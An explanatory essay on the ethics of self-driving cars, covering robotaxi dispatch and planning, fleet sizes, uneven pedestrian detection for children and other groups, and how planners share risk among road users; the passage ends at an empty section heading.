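# The ethics of self-driving cars: vehicles, fleets and roads

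## What does a self-driving car decide, and who makes those choices?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that does all the driving itself, at least within stated limits. Engineers experimented with such cars for decades before the public could ride in one. In 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering taxi rides with nobody at the wheel. As of late 2026, several American and Chinese companies run thousands of robotaxis, which are self-driving cars that people hail through an app.

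Driving requires many judgements about other people, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or whether to wait for someone who hesitates at a crossing. A human driver makes these judgements on the spot, but for a self-driving car, people made most of them earlier, when they wrote the software, picked its training data or signed its permit. A single robotaxi trip is enough to show where those earlier choices affect the driving.

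### One trip, from request to empty car

When someone in San Francisco requests a ride across town, the company's dispatch software first checks that the pick-up point and destination are both inside the service area, the mapped area where the company offers rides. It then compares the free cars by distance, battery charge and expected demand elsewhere, and either assigns one or declines the request. Managers draw the service area's boundary, within what regulators permit, and often redraw it. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five places within about a week, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. The shape of the service area, as well as its size, affects which trips passengers can book. In Guangzhou, the Chinese operator Pony.ai used to run separate zones in the city centre and the district of Nansha. The two now form one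 area of more than 1,000 square kilometres, and passengers can book the long ride between them, according to the company's quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026).

To choose a route, the software treats the road network as junctions joined by links and gives each link a weight. The weight is mostly expected travel time, plus penalties that engineers add for things they would prefer the car to avoid, such as a left turn across fast oncoming traffic. A search algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight. The city's traffic department has already set the speed limits, one-way streets and banned turns. A regulator can also ban self-driving cars from a whole class of road. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 operating areas until November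 2026, when it paused freeway driving nationwide after a ban in California.

Once the car is moving, four computations repeat many times a second: perception, prediction, planning and control.

A self-driving car's perception software takes readings from cameras and, on many cars, from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A neural network converts these readings into a list of objects and people, each with a position, a size, a category such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network learned its categories largely from examples in which human labellers had drawn boxes round people and vehicles. Whoever wrote the labellers' instructions had to decide whether to count a man on an electric scooter as a pedestrian, or a child whose head just shows above a parked car. Engineers also choose the confidence score below which the software ignores a detection.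 Setting it too high makes the car miss people, while setting it too low makes it brake for shadows and plastic bags.

Suppose the car has detected a man at the kerb with one foot in the road. Its prediction software estimates a handful of paths he might take over the next several seconds and the probability of each, perhaps 90 per cent that he waits and 10 per cent that he crosses. These estimates come from recordings of how people moved, so the engineers who choose the recordings also choose whose habits count as normal.

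The planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds, then generates many trajectories. A trajectory is one candidate path through space and time. Each gets a score, which in simplified form looks like this:

*J* = *w*₁ × risk + *w*₂ × delay + *w*₃ × discomfort

Risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. The car chooses the trajectory with the lowest *J* that breaks no hard constraint, such as staying on the road. Engineers make a value judgement when they pick or tune the weights. In an invented example, driving past the man at the kerb at full speed has a risk of 0.010 and causes no delay, while slowing down has a risk of 0.002 and adds two seconds. If we ignore discomfort and count each second of delay as 1, the car slows down only if 0.008 × *w*₁ is greater than 2, which means a risk weight above 250.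 An engineer who sets the weight at 200 has decided, without the man being able to know, that the car will keep its speed.

Control converts the planner's trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. It raises few ethical questions because it only carries out the plan.

Near the destination, the software looks for a place to stop, weighing how far the passenger would have to walk against how much the car would obstruct everyone else. The city decides where stopping is legal. When every legal space is full, the company decides whether the car should double-park for a minute or drop the passenger on the next street to walk from there.

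After a passenger gets out, the dispatch software sends the car to the next passenger, to a charger or to a street where demand will probably rise. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, explains that with too few cars, passengers wait longer and the cars travel further to reach them, while with too many, each car gets fewer orders and empty driving may grow. Managers decide how many cars to run, but their decision also affects other road users. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to report that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California.

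### One network in place of the chain

Engineers can also replace perception, prediction and planning with a single network that maps sensor readings directly to a trajectory, or to steering and braking. This is called end-to-end driving. They usually train the network first to imitate recordings of human drivers. They may then improve it by reinforcement learning, adjusting it over many simulated drives to raise a numerical score computed by a reward function.

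Pony.ai trains its driving model in these two stages. The first builds basic skill. Pony.ai maintains that the second is the only way to get past the limits of human driving data and deal with rare dangerous situations. This training needs an enormous amount of simulated driving. In November 2026 the Chinese technology company Baidu launched Apollo World, a system that produces artificial camera and lidar readings to train its robotaxis. Baidu puts the output at up to 100,000 km of driving a day, about what one test car with a safety driver covers in three years, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

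In the chain, if the perception stage misses or discards a person, the planner cannot take that person into account, however heavily it weighs risk. A single network does not have to sort the scene into a fixed set of object categories, so it can react to a turned head or a hand on a pram even if no engineer made a category for either. But after a crash, investigators may find no list of detected people to examine and no single weight on risk to read. Engineers still make value judgements when they choose which human drivers the network imitates and when they set its reward function, where a large reward for making progress has much the same effect as a small weight on risk. In practice the two designs overlap, since engineers can train all the stages together and still keep a readable list of objects in the middle.

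### Automation levels, operating limits and remote assistance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 0, a human does all the driving. A Level 1 system helps with steering or speed, and a Level 2 system helps with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the system monitors the road in certain conditions, but a human must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no human to take over within its conditions, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 car would drive wherever and whenever a human could, and no company has built one.

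The levels describe what the human must be ready to do, not how well the car drives. One company can also operate at two levels at once. Tesla sells private owners a Level 2 system that they must supervise, while some of its robotaxis run with no supervisor aboard.

Driverless robotaxis are Level 4, so they can drive themselves only within certain operating limits, which engineers call the "operational design domain". These are the places, speeds, weather and road types for which the company designed the system. Engineers propose the limits, managers may narrow them for commercial reasons, and regulators can narrow them further. The software also has to recognise when the car is about to go outside them. For example, a clear freeway can turn into a construction site where a worker directs traffic by hand, and the car must then slow down, stop or get help.

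When a car's software cannot determine with confidence what to do, remote assistance staff can advise it. Typically the car sends camera images and a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and a person answers it or suggests a way round. The car controls its own steering and brakes throughout. Remote driving, where a person steers the car over a data link, is a separate arrangement and depends much more on the quality of the connection. People therefore still take part in running "driverless" cars, and Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, points out that a growing fleet needs more of these workers as well as more vehicles.

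### How many cars there are

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It plans to use part of 5 billion dollars of new debt to expand to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf mentions a reported interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, about twice the number in October. The company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. But the cars are concentrated in a few cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, against a few dozen in Denver. In California alone, Hubbard counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day.

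Tesla is the main American challenger, but its figures need more careful reading. In one October week its cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026) notes in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the comparison used Tesla's latest week but Waymo's average for April to June, and that Waymo drives about seven times as far nationwide. In December Tesla also announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that includes supervised miles. Tesla has also registered Cybercabs, two-seaters without steering wheels or pedals, but Hale (2026) found in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged fewer than half of them.

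In China the largest operator is Baidu's Apollo Go. By the end of October it had covered more than 390 million km (about 242 million miles), according to Baidu's results as reported in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). This total may not be comparable with the 271.3 million miles Waymo had reached by June, because Waymo counts only miles without a human driver, while Baidu may include cars with a safety driver aboard. Baidu also cites 30 cities, though 虎嗅网 describes some of them as still at the testing stage. In Wuhan, once its showcase, Apollo Go suspended paid rides after many cars stopped abnormally in late March, and in November it was still running road tests for a phased return. Two smaller Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony.ai, publish fleet sizes. *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网, gives WeRide about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles worldwide, only some of which are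 robotaxis.

| Operator | Cars | Distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 (October 2026) | 3.90 million driverless miles a week (April to June) | Dimauro; Lambert |
| Tesla | 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas (November), plus Model Ys | 558,000 driverless miles in its best week (by October) | Hale; Lambert |
| Apollo Go | – | about 34 million autonomous km (July to September) | 杨 |
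| WeRide | over 2,300 robotaxis (October) | – | 东方财富网 |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 robotaxis (September), target 3,500 by year end | – | Pony AI |

### From one car to traffic and roads

Self-driving cars are now numerous enough to meet one another every day, so some ethical questions involve more than a single vehicle. The questions arise at three levels. At the vehicle level, one car detects people and distributes risk among them. At the fleet and traffic level, many cars running shared software affect how traffic moves through a city. At the road level, governments and companies decide how streets are built, who pays for them and who sets the rules.

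Much of the early ethical writing focused on the single vehicle, particularly on versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics*, call such work necessary but insufficient. Traffic is an obstacle to any one car, but as a whole it has features that belong to no particular car, so studying cars one at a time cannot settle whether it is right to put them on public roads. They use "system level" to mean either several road users interacting on one stretch of road or the whole industry interacting with regulators, police, consumers and the public.

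The first scenario from Borenstein and colleagues takes place on a congested highway. Car A, a Tesla at Level 2 or 3, wants to leave by the next exit. Car B, a Waymo at Level 3 or 4, is coming up the on-ramp and wants to join. They are exactly side by side, with other vehicles close in front and behind, so one has to give way. To settle which, somebody would have to write a rule of priority, get rival companies to accept it and decide whether it binds human drivers too. The person in Car A makes the problem worse, because they might grab the wheel at any moment or fail to take over when they should. Borenstein and colleagues argue that Car B may not be able to avoid the conflict by sensing Car A early and adjusting its speed, because tailgating drivers may leave it no gap to adjust into, and two differently designed systems may misjudge each other.

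The second scenario is a busy city junction with the same two cars, some pedestrians, a cyclist, a motorcyclist, a driver who is texting and a squirrel. Most of the trouble here comes from what people believe about the cars. Some people will exploit the cars' caution by weaving between them. Others will assume every self-driving car has a human backup, or expect one model to behave like another. Drivers stuck behind a car that obeys every rule may lose their temper.

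These are thought experiments, so they don't show how often such situations occur. The merging case is a decent answer to the objection that traffic is only the sum of what each car does, and that good enough cars would therefore make good traffic. Both cars can be faultless by their own makers' standards and still block each other, because priority is a relation between them and neither maker can fix it alone. The example was written with privately owned cars in mind, but it also applies to the rival driverless fleets that Waymo and Tesla now run on the same streets in Austin. A Cybercab has no steering wheel for a passenger to grab, which removes one complication but leaves open which company's car has priority.

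Borenstein and colleagues consider three remedies and find problems with each:

- Common safety standards could fix things like following distance, but cars differ in weight and brakes, and fierce competitors have little reason to agree early.
- Radio links between vehicles would let them coordinate. They would also give hackers a way in and might expose one company's secrets to another.
- A central controller could dispatch cars through a junction without traffic lights, but it is unclear how it would dispatch a pedestrian, or what would happen when it broke down.

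They even suggest that a full analysis might favour expanding rail over encouraging self-driving cars at all, though they leave that argument undeveloped.

To decide who is responsible, they borrow a rule that a group of computing professionals and ethicists drew up in 2010. Under this rule, the people who design, develop or deploy a computing system are morally responsible for its foreseeable effects, and they share that responsibility with others who do the same or who knowingly use it. On the San Francisco trip, this includes the engineer who set the risk weight, the manager who drew the service area and, to some degree, the passenger. The rule does not specify how much of the blame each should carry, and the authors admit that "foreseeable" is hard to define when so many kinds of road user interact. But they reject the idea that this difficulty excuses anyone, because developers know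 their own systems best and are best placed to predict how many of them will behave together on a street.

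## Do the cars detect everyone on the road equally well?

A self-driving car's planner can account for the risk to a person only if the perception system has detected that person. In published tests, research detectors miss children far more often than adults. The evidence that detection varies by skin tone is weaker than often assumed, and there is hardly any evidence on how well detectors find wheelchair users.

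### How researchers score a detector

A pedestrian detector is usually a neural network that draws boxes around people in camera images. During training, a program compares the network's boxes with those drawn by labellers and computes a number, called the loss, that grows with the errors. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

To score the detector, researchers run it on other labelled images and check how well its boxes match the labelled ones. They divide the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes around a person are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, but the detector's sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives a ratio of 0.6. Most researchers accept anything above 0.5, so the person counts as detected. Under a stricter threshold of 0.75, the same box would count as a miss.

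The miss rate is the number of people a detector misses divided by the number of people labelled in the test data. In an invented test with 1,000 adults and 100 children, a detector misses 200 adults and 40 children. Its miss rate is 20 per cent for adults and 40 per cent for children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The overall miss rate is 21.8 per cent, and someone who saw only that figure would not know that the detector misses children twice as often as adults.

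A miss rate also depends on the confidence score that engineers require before accepting a detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured this for YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector. It missed about 6 per cent of pedestrians when they accepted every detection and 62 per cent when they required a confidence score of 0.75.

### Skin tone and the balance of the data

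Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) started the debate about skin tone with *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They took BDD100K, a public set of American driving images, and, with help from paid online workers, sorted the larger and clearer pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. They then ran eight versions of two standard detectors and measured average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it raises false alarms. Under a strict test of how closely the detector's box must match the person's position, the score was 67.1 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 per cent for darker-skinned people. Under the usual, looser test, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4 per cent.

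The detectors found both groups about equally well but fitted their boxes less tightly around darker-skinned people. A badly fitted box can make a car misjudge where someone is standing, but that is a smaller failure than missing them. The test images included only 100 darker-skinned people. The researchers calculated that the score for that group could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. Still, the pattern held across most of the models and training settings they tried, and it remained when they removed people who were partly hidden.

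Wilson and colleagues also looked for a cause. The training images held about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so the network had fewer darker-skinned examples to learn from, and errors on the larger group dominated the loss. They tested the effect of the loss by counting each darker-skinned person three times as heavily in training. The strict score rose for both groups, from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed only slightly, from 6.3 points to 5.1.

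Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader test in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They chose eight detectors, four built for objects in general and four built for pedestrians, and ran them on 8,311 images from four European and American datasets. They used 16,070 labels for gender, 20,115 for age and 3,513 for skin tone. Two people labelled gender and age independently from appearance, and a third settled disagreements. The average miss rates were:

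| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Male | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Female | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The underlying figures show that the detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, or about 1.85 times as high. The summary of the work describes the rate for children as "20.14% higher", which reads as a relative difference. The gaps for gender (1.19 percentage points) and skin tone (0.44 percentage points) are not statistically significant on average.

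On average, the detectors missed slightly more lighter-skinned people than darker-skinned people, the opposite of what most readers would expect. Three of the four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points, while three of the four pedestrian detectors leaned the other way by amounts that could be chance. Li and colleagues reused the labels that Wilson's team had made for its training images and applied the looser box test, so their result fits the nearly equal scores on that test from 2019. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*, and other researchers still cite it for that claim, which the later figures don't support.

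### Children and people who are partly hidden

The result for children is much sturdier. All eight detectors did worse on them, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The labels included only 591 children, so Li and colleagues checked whether the imbalance had distorted the comparison by cutting the number of adults in the test to as little as a fifth. The gap hardly moved. (This changed only the test images, so it doesn't reveal how much training on more children would help.)

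Size is the most likely reason that the detectors miss children more often than adults. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, so the network has less information to use, and the people the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes whatever their age. Detection is probably harder on real streets than in the test, because Li and colleagues left out anyone who was less than 50 pixels tall or heavily hidden.

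Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied how hidden body parts affect detection, using 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. Labels marked 17 points on each body, such as ankles, elbows and eyes, and whether each was visible. Averaged over eight detectors, a hidden ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for a hidden wrist, elbow or shoulder and 4.7 for part of the head. The detectors also missed people with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people in mid-stride. They missed people seen from the side, as someone crossing in front of a car usually is, 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind.

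These gaps persisted among people who filled more of the image, so size alone doesn't explain them. They were much smaller in the best detector, which missed 5.6 per cent of people overall and lost only about 6 points when the lower body was hidden. A child stepping out between parked cars is small, side-on and hidden from the waist down, so several of these difficulties occur together.

### Night, rain and fog

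Darkness reduces the contrast between a person and the background. In the tests by Li and colleagues, miss rates rose at night for every group. The detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day, but at night the miss rate was 3.37 percentage points higher for women, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. The cause of this gap is still unclear. Rain also raised miss rates for everyone, possibly because of drops on the lens. The gaps between groups stayed about the same in rain, though only 277 of the images showed it.

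*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) used a driving simulator, because researchers can't photograph the same person on the same street in every kind of weather. It tested a transformer, a newer type of detector, on computer-generated pedestrians in five levels of fog. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector was consistently worse at finding small bodies. The largest gap in detection between body sizes was 9.5 points in clear air and 3.2 at 75 per cent fog. Detection got worse for everybody as the gap narrowed, so the smaller gap doesn't mean the detector was better at finding children in fog.

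Pathiraja and colleagues' results from real photographs were less consistent. On a full set of images, the detector was best at detecting people with the lightest skin. When the researchers kept only images in which everyone had the same skin-tone label, it was better at detecting people with darker skin by most measures. If the choice of images can reverse the result, there is little reason to trust a single figure for skin-tone bias.

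### People whom the labels leave out

A miss rate for a group can be computed only if the people in that group are labelled. Li and colleagues left out disability because they could not identify it consistently in images from car cameras, so they have no figure for wheelchair users. Other datasets help little. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one with more than 17,000 images and separate categories for wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but it covers only indoor places such as hospitals. A second dataset has 5,819 images. *WheelPose* (2024), a project to generate artificial images of wheelchair users, cites a survey of 704 open datasets that found none showing disabled people doing everyday tasks.

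DREDF (2025), an American disability-rights advocacy group, argues that the data used to train self-driving cars often leave out wheelchair users. This claim is not a measurement, but it is consistent with the public datasets. Companies may have better private datasets.

The instructions given to labellers also matter. Wilson and colleagues noticed that one dataset often includes a person's suitcase or umbrella in the "person" box, while another leaves it out. Including or leaving out a wheelchair could determine whether the detector's box overlaps the labeller's enough to count as a match.

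The closest test from 2026 is in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, which examines how well networks recognise types of wheelchair in photographs, so that a car could prepare for boarding. It does not measure how often a moving car would miss someone crossing the road in a wheelchair. Its point that wheelchairs do not all look alike still applies to detection, because a detector trained on a few manual chairs may not recognise a powered one.

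### From a missed box to an injury

A detection gap in these tests does not necessarily mean an equal gap in injuries. The researchers ran detectors from published research on single camera images, whereas a robotaxi processes many images a second and often also has lidar and radar. Lidar measures distance, not colour, so skin tone should affect it much less, but a child still reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult.

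A rough calculation shows how much repeated images could help. Suppose a detector misses 44 per cent of children and 24 per cent of adults in each image, and the misses are independent. The chance of missing the same person five times running is about 1.6 per cent for a child and 0.08 per cent for an adult. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than 2, but the detector goes from being less than twice as likely to miss the child as the adult to being about 20 times as likely. The real benefit is smaller because misses are not independent in practice. A parked van that hides a child in one image will probably hide them in the next.

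Detecting someone late is also a failure, because the car has less room to brake. Detecting someone but putting them in the wrong category is a failure too. An Uber test car's software made this mistake before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Complete cars have been tested too, but not for whether they detect everyone equally well. The motoring organisation AAA (2025) tested automatic emergency braking in recent production cars by driving them at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing their path. The systems failed to detect the dummy about 40 per cent of the time after dark, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025), and high-visibility clothing sometimes made matters worse. These cars were not self-driving, since the systems only assist a human driver, and a test with one adult dummy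 can't compare groups.

Robotaxi companies publish little about how well their cars detect different groups of people, so outsiders cannot tell how much of any gap in detection remains in a finished car. The gap for children seems the most likely to remain, because smaller people are harder for several kinds of sensor to detect. Any gap by skin tone is a more serious concern for cars that rely only on cameras.

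### Which standard of fairness fits?

Most of these researchers judge a detector by whether its miss rates are equal across groups, a standard they call equal opportunity. Relying on that standard alone can lead to choosing the wrong detector. Of the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, CSP had the smallest gap in miss rates between children and adults, at 12.7 percentage points, compared with 20.8 for Faster R-CNN. But CSP missed half of the children, and Faster R-CNN missed about a quarter. A regulator who chose CSP for its smaller gap would put more children at risk without benefiting adults.

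Setting a minimum detection standard for every group avoids this, because a company could not meet it by making its cars worse at detecting adults. A regulator could require, for example, that a car miss no more than a stated share of children, adults or wheelchair users at the distance from which it can still stop. CCD, a coalition of American disability organisations, supports something close to this when it asks that companies' safety cases cover both detecting vulnerable road users and responding to them properly. It would be hard to choose the permitted share, list the groups and collect enough examples of each. A minimum would also still allow cars to detect some groups better than others, as long as every group met it.

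Equal injury risk comes closer to what people care about because it reflects how the whole car performs, including its speed and brakes. But serious crashes are rare, so a difference might show up in the records only after many people had been hurt. Injury rates also depend on where people walk, how they behave and how fragile they are. The same impact may injure an older person more than a younger one, so equal injury risk could require the car to give older people more room.

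The minimum is the best of these standards for a permit because a regulator can test it before the cars carry passengers. Miss-rate gaps still help find weaknesses, and injury records can later show whether the minimum was strict enough.

### Learning from drivers who yield unequally

A car that detects everyone equally well could still treat them differently. Engineers often train driving networks to imitate human drivers, and there is some evidence that human drivers do not yield equally to everyone.

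Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) tested whether human drivers yield equally to Black and White pedestrians in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*. Three Black and three White men in their twenties, matched for build and identically dressed, took turns waiting at a marked crossing in Portland, Oregon. Over 88 usable trials, an average of 2.02 cars passed the Black men before one yielded, compared with 0.98 for the White men. The Black men waited an average of 9.79 seconds and the White men 7.40. The first car to arrive stopped at similar rates for both groups, so the difference came mainly from the cars behind it. Oregon law did not require drivers to stop until a pedestrian had stepped into the road, so the experiment measured courtesy more than obedience to the law.

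In a follow-up, Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) included women and watched one Portland crossing before and after the city added stripes and signs. Before the change, few drivers stopped for anyone, with little difference between groups. Afterward, many more stopped, but they stopped less often for Black pedestrians and for men.

In a Las Vegas experiment reported in *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), drivers at a crossing in a high-income area yielded slightly more often to a Black woman waiting at the kerb than to a White woman, but more of them drove through while the Black woman was in the road than while the White woman was. The experiment used only one woman of each race, so it could not separate the effect of race from other differences between the two.

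A network trained to imitate human drivers could learn to slow less often for Black pedestrians, even if nobody labelled race or intended harm. Training reduces the difference between the network's driving and the recordings. If the recorded drivers slowed less often for Black pedestrians, a network that responds to skin colour would match the recordings slightly better than one that ignores it. The risk is lower in a system with separate perception and planning stages if the planner receives only a box marked "pedestrian". Engineers can also select recordings of courteous drivers, reward yielding during reinforcement learning, or impose a hard rule that the car stops for anyone waiting at a marked crossing.

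Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose language and vision models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions, yield equally to different pedestrians. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, they wrote 3,157 crossing scenarios and changed only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped 92 per cent of the time when the pedestrian's gender was unspecified and 61 per cent when the pedestrian was female. It stopped 10 per cent of the time for a pedestrian described as "paralysed". GPT-4o almost always stopped, with only small differences between groups.

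One study tested vision models on photographs, comparing each model's decision to stop with its own classification of the person's skin tone or race. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 per cent of the people it classed as fair-skinned and none of those it classed as dark-skinned. SPHINX stopped for 20 per cent of the people it classed as Black and 10 per cent of those it classed as White. Regardless of these differences, both models stopped too rarely for people who needed to cross to be fit to drive.

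These results show that a description of a person can change a model's decision. Yoldas and colleagues did not trace the differences back to training data, so they haven't shown that the models learned them from human drivers, though the word "inherit" in the title suggests it. They also did not test a car. Nobody appears to have shown that any self-driving car yields differently to pedestrians of different races. Researchers could look for this by repeating the Portland experiment, which took five days, at a crossing that robotaxis use often. Matched pedestrians would try to cross while observers counted the cars that passed.

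## How should a car share out risk in ordinary driving?

Once a car has detected the people around it, its planner has to divide risk among them. It does this continuously, mostly when nothing is going wrong. Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that routine manoeuvres, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning left across oncoming traffic, deserve more attention from ethicists than they get.

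One of his reasons is that programmers have to be specific. A human driver told to slow down near a crossing knows roughly what to do, but an engineer has to turn that advice into numbers, and the right numbers depend on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are in that street at that hour. His other reason is that a setting in a self-driving car's software applies to every car that runs it, at every crossing, whereas one person's driving habits make little difference to a city's injuries.

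Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a situation that hardly looks like a moral problem: a car is driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the cyclist's risk, while moving left increases the risk to the car's own passengers, because the lorry is much heavier than the car. Staying in the middle is also a choice about how to share the risk. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, holds that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics, and human drivers transfer risk whenever they cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room.

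### Small shifts over many trips

A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a car that protects the car but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Drivers who fit one do not choose to injure a particular person, but if enough drivers fit them, more pedestrians get badly hurt. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) compares this device with the trolley problem to shift the question from who should die in a crash to who bears how much risk.

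Like a bull bar, a car's lane position can shift risk from its passengers to people outside. Suppose a company's cars pass cyclists 400 million times a year (all the numbers are invented). When the cars keep to the middle of the lane, each pass has a 1 in 100 million chance of seriously injuring the cyclist and a 2.5 in 100 million chance of seriously injuring a passenger. An update then moves every car slightly towards the cyclist, and both chances become 1.5 in 100 million. Serious injuries per year fall from 10 to 6 among passengers and rise from 4 to 6 among cyclists. No cyclist could notice the difference, and no investigator could trace a particular injury to the update.

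The total falls from 14 to 12, so the company could truthfully call the update a safety improvement. Goodall uses this kind of case to argue against judging by totals alone, since society may reject a change that reduces overall deaths if more cyclists die. That seems right for the lane example, where the cyclists get none of the benefit and had no say in the change.

Companies have a commercial reason to shift risk from passengers to other road users, because passengers choose the car. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that cars should minimise overall risk but preferred a car that put their own safety first. Himmelreich describes a legal incentive as well. In American law, damages depend partly on lost income, so a crash in a rich district tends to cost a company more than the same crash in a poor one. A company that wanted to keep its liability constant could make its cars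 drive more carefully where people earn more. Himmelreich does not accuse any company of doing this.

### From candidate trajectories to a risk for each person

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) present a planner they built to make explicit how risk is shared, and they published its code. Ten times a second, it generates trajectories for the next two seconds. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to every nearby road user rather than a single overall risk. It then normally uses a cost function to choose among only the valid trajectories. A valid trajectory is physically possible, free of expected collisions and below a maximum acceptable risk.

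The planner estimates the probability of a collision, *p*, using a neural network that predicts where each road user will be at every tenth of a second. Each prediction is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the most likely position. The planner adds up the probability within the area the car's body would occupy.

It also estimates the harm, *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1. This depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, the change is:

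Δ*v* = *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between their directions. Take a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h that hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is doing 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2. A second formula converts the change in speed into harm:

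*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂))

The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, and *c*₂ depends on where on the vehicle the impact falls. The result is the probability of a serious injury or worse. They fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, who have nothing around them to protect them. They deliberately left out age and gender, and ignored property damage.

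The risk to one road user is then the largest value that *p* × *H* reaches during the two seconds. The researchers don't add up the values over time, because the chances of hitting the same cyclist now and a tenth of a second later are not independent.

### Maximum acceptable risk

A planner that refused all risk could never drive. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore set a maximum acceptable risk, which the planner may exceed only if every available trajectory does. When that happens, it chooses by risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress, until an acceptable trajectory appears. Speed limits work a little like this maximum, since they imply a judgement about how much danger is worth accepting to keep traffic moving.

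In one simulation, Geisslinger put the car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a ceiling on risk, the planner overtook, because it gave the delay more weight than the risk. With a ceiling of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, although it had no rule about overtaking. This worked when it planned two seconds ahead, but with only one second it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking before it started.

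A ceiling on the risk of each manoeuvre also doesn't limit the total risk from many manoeuvres. A car that carried out a thousand manoeuvres just below a ceiling of one in 100,000 would impose a total risk of nearly one in 100. This makes the ceiling hard to set, and the researchers leave that decision to society.

### The four terms of the risk cost

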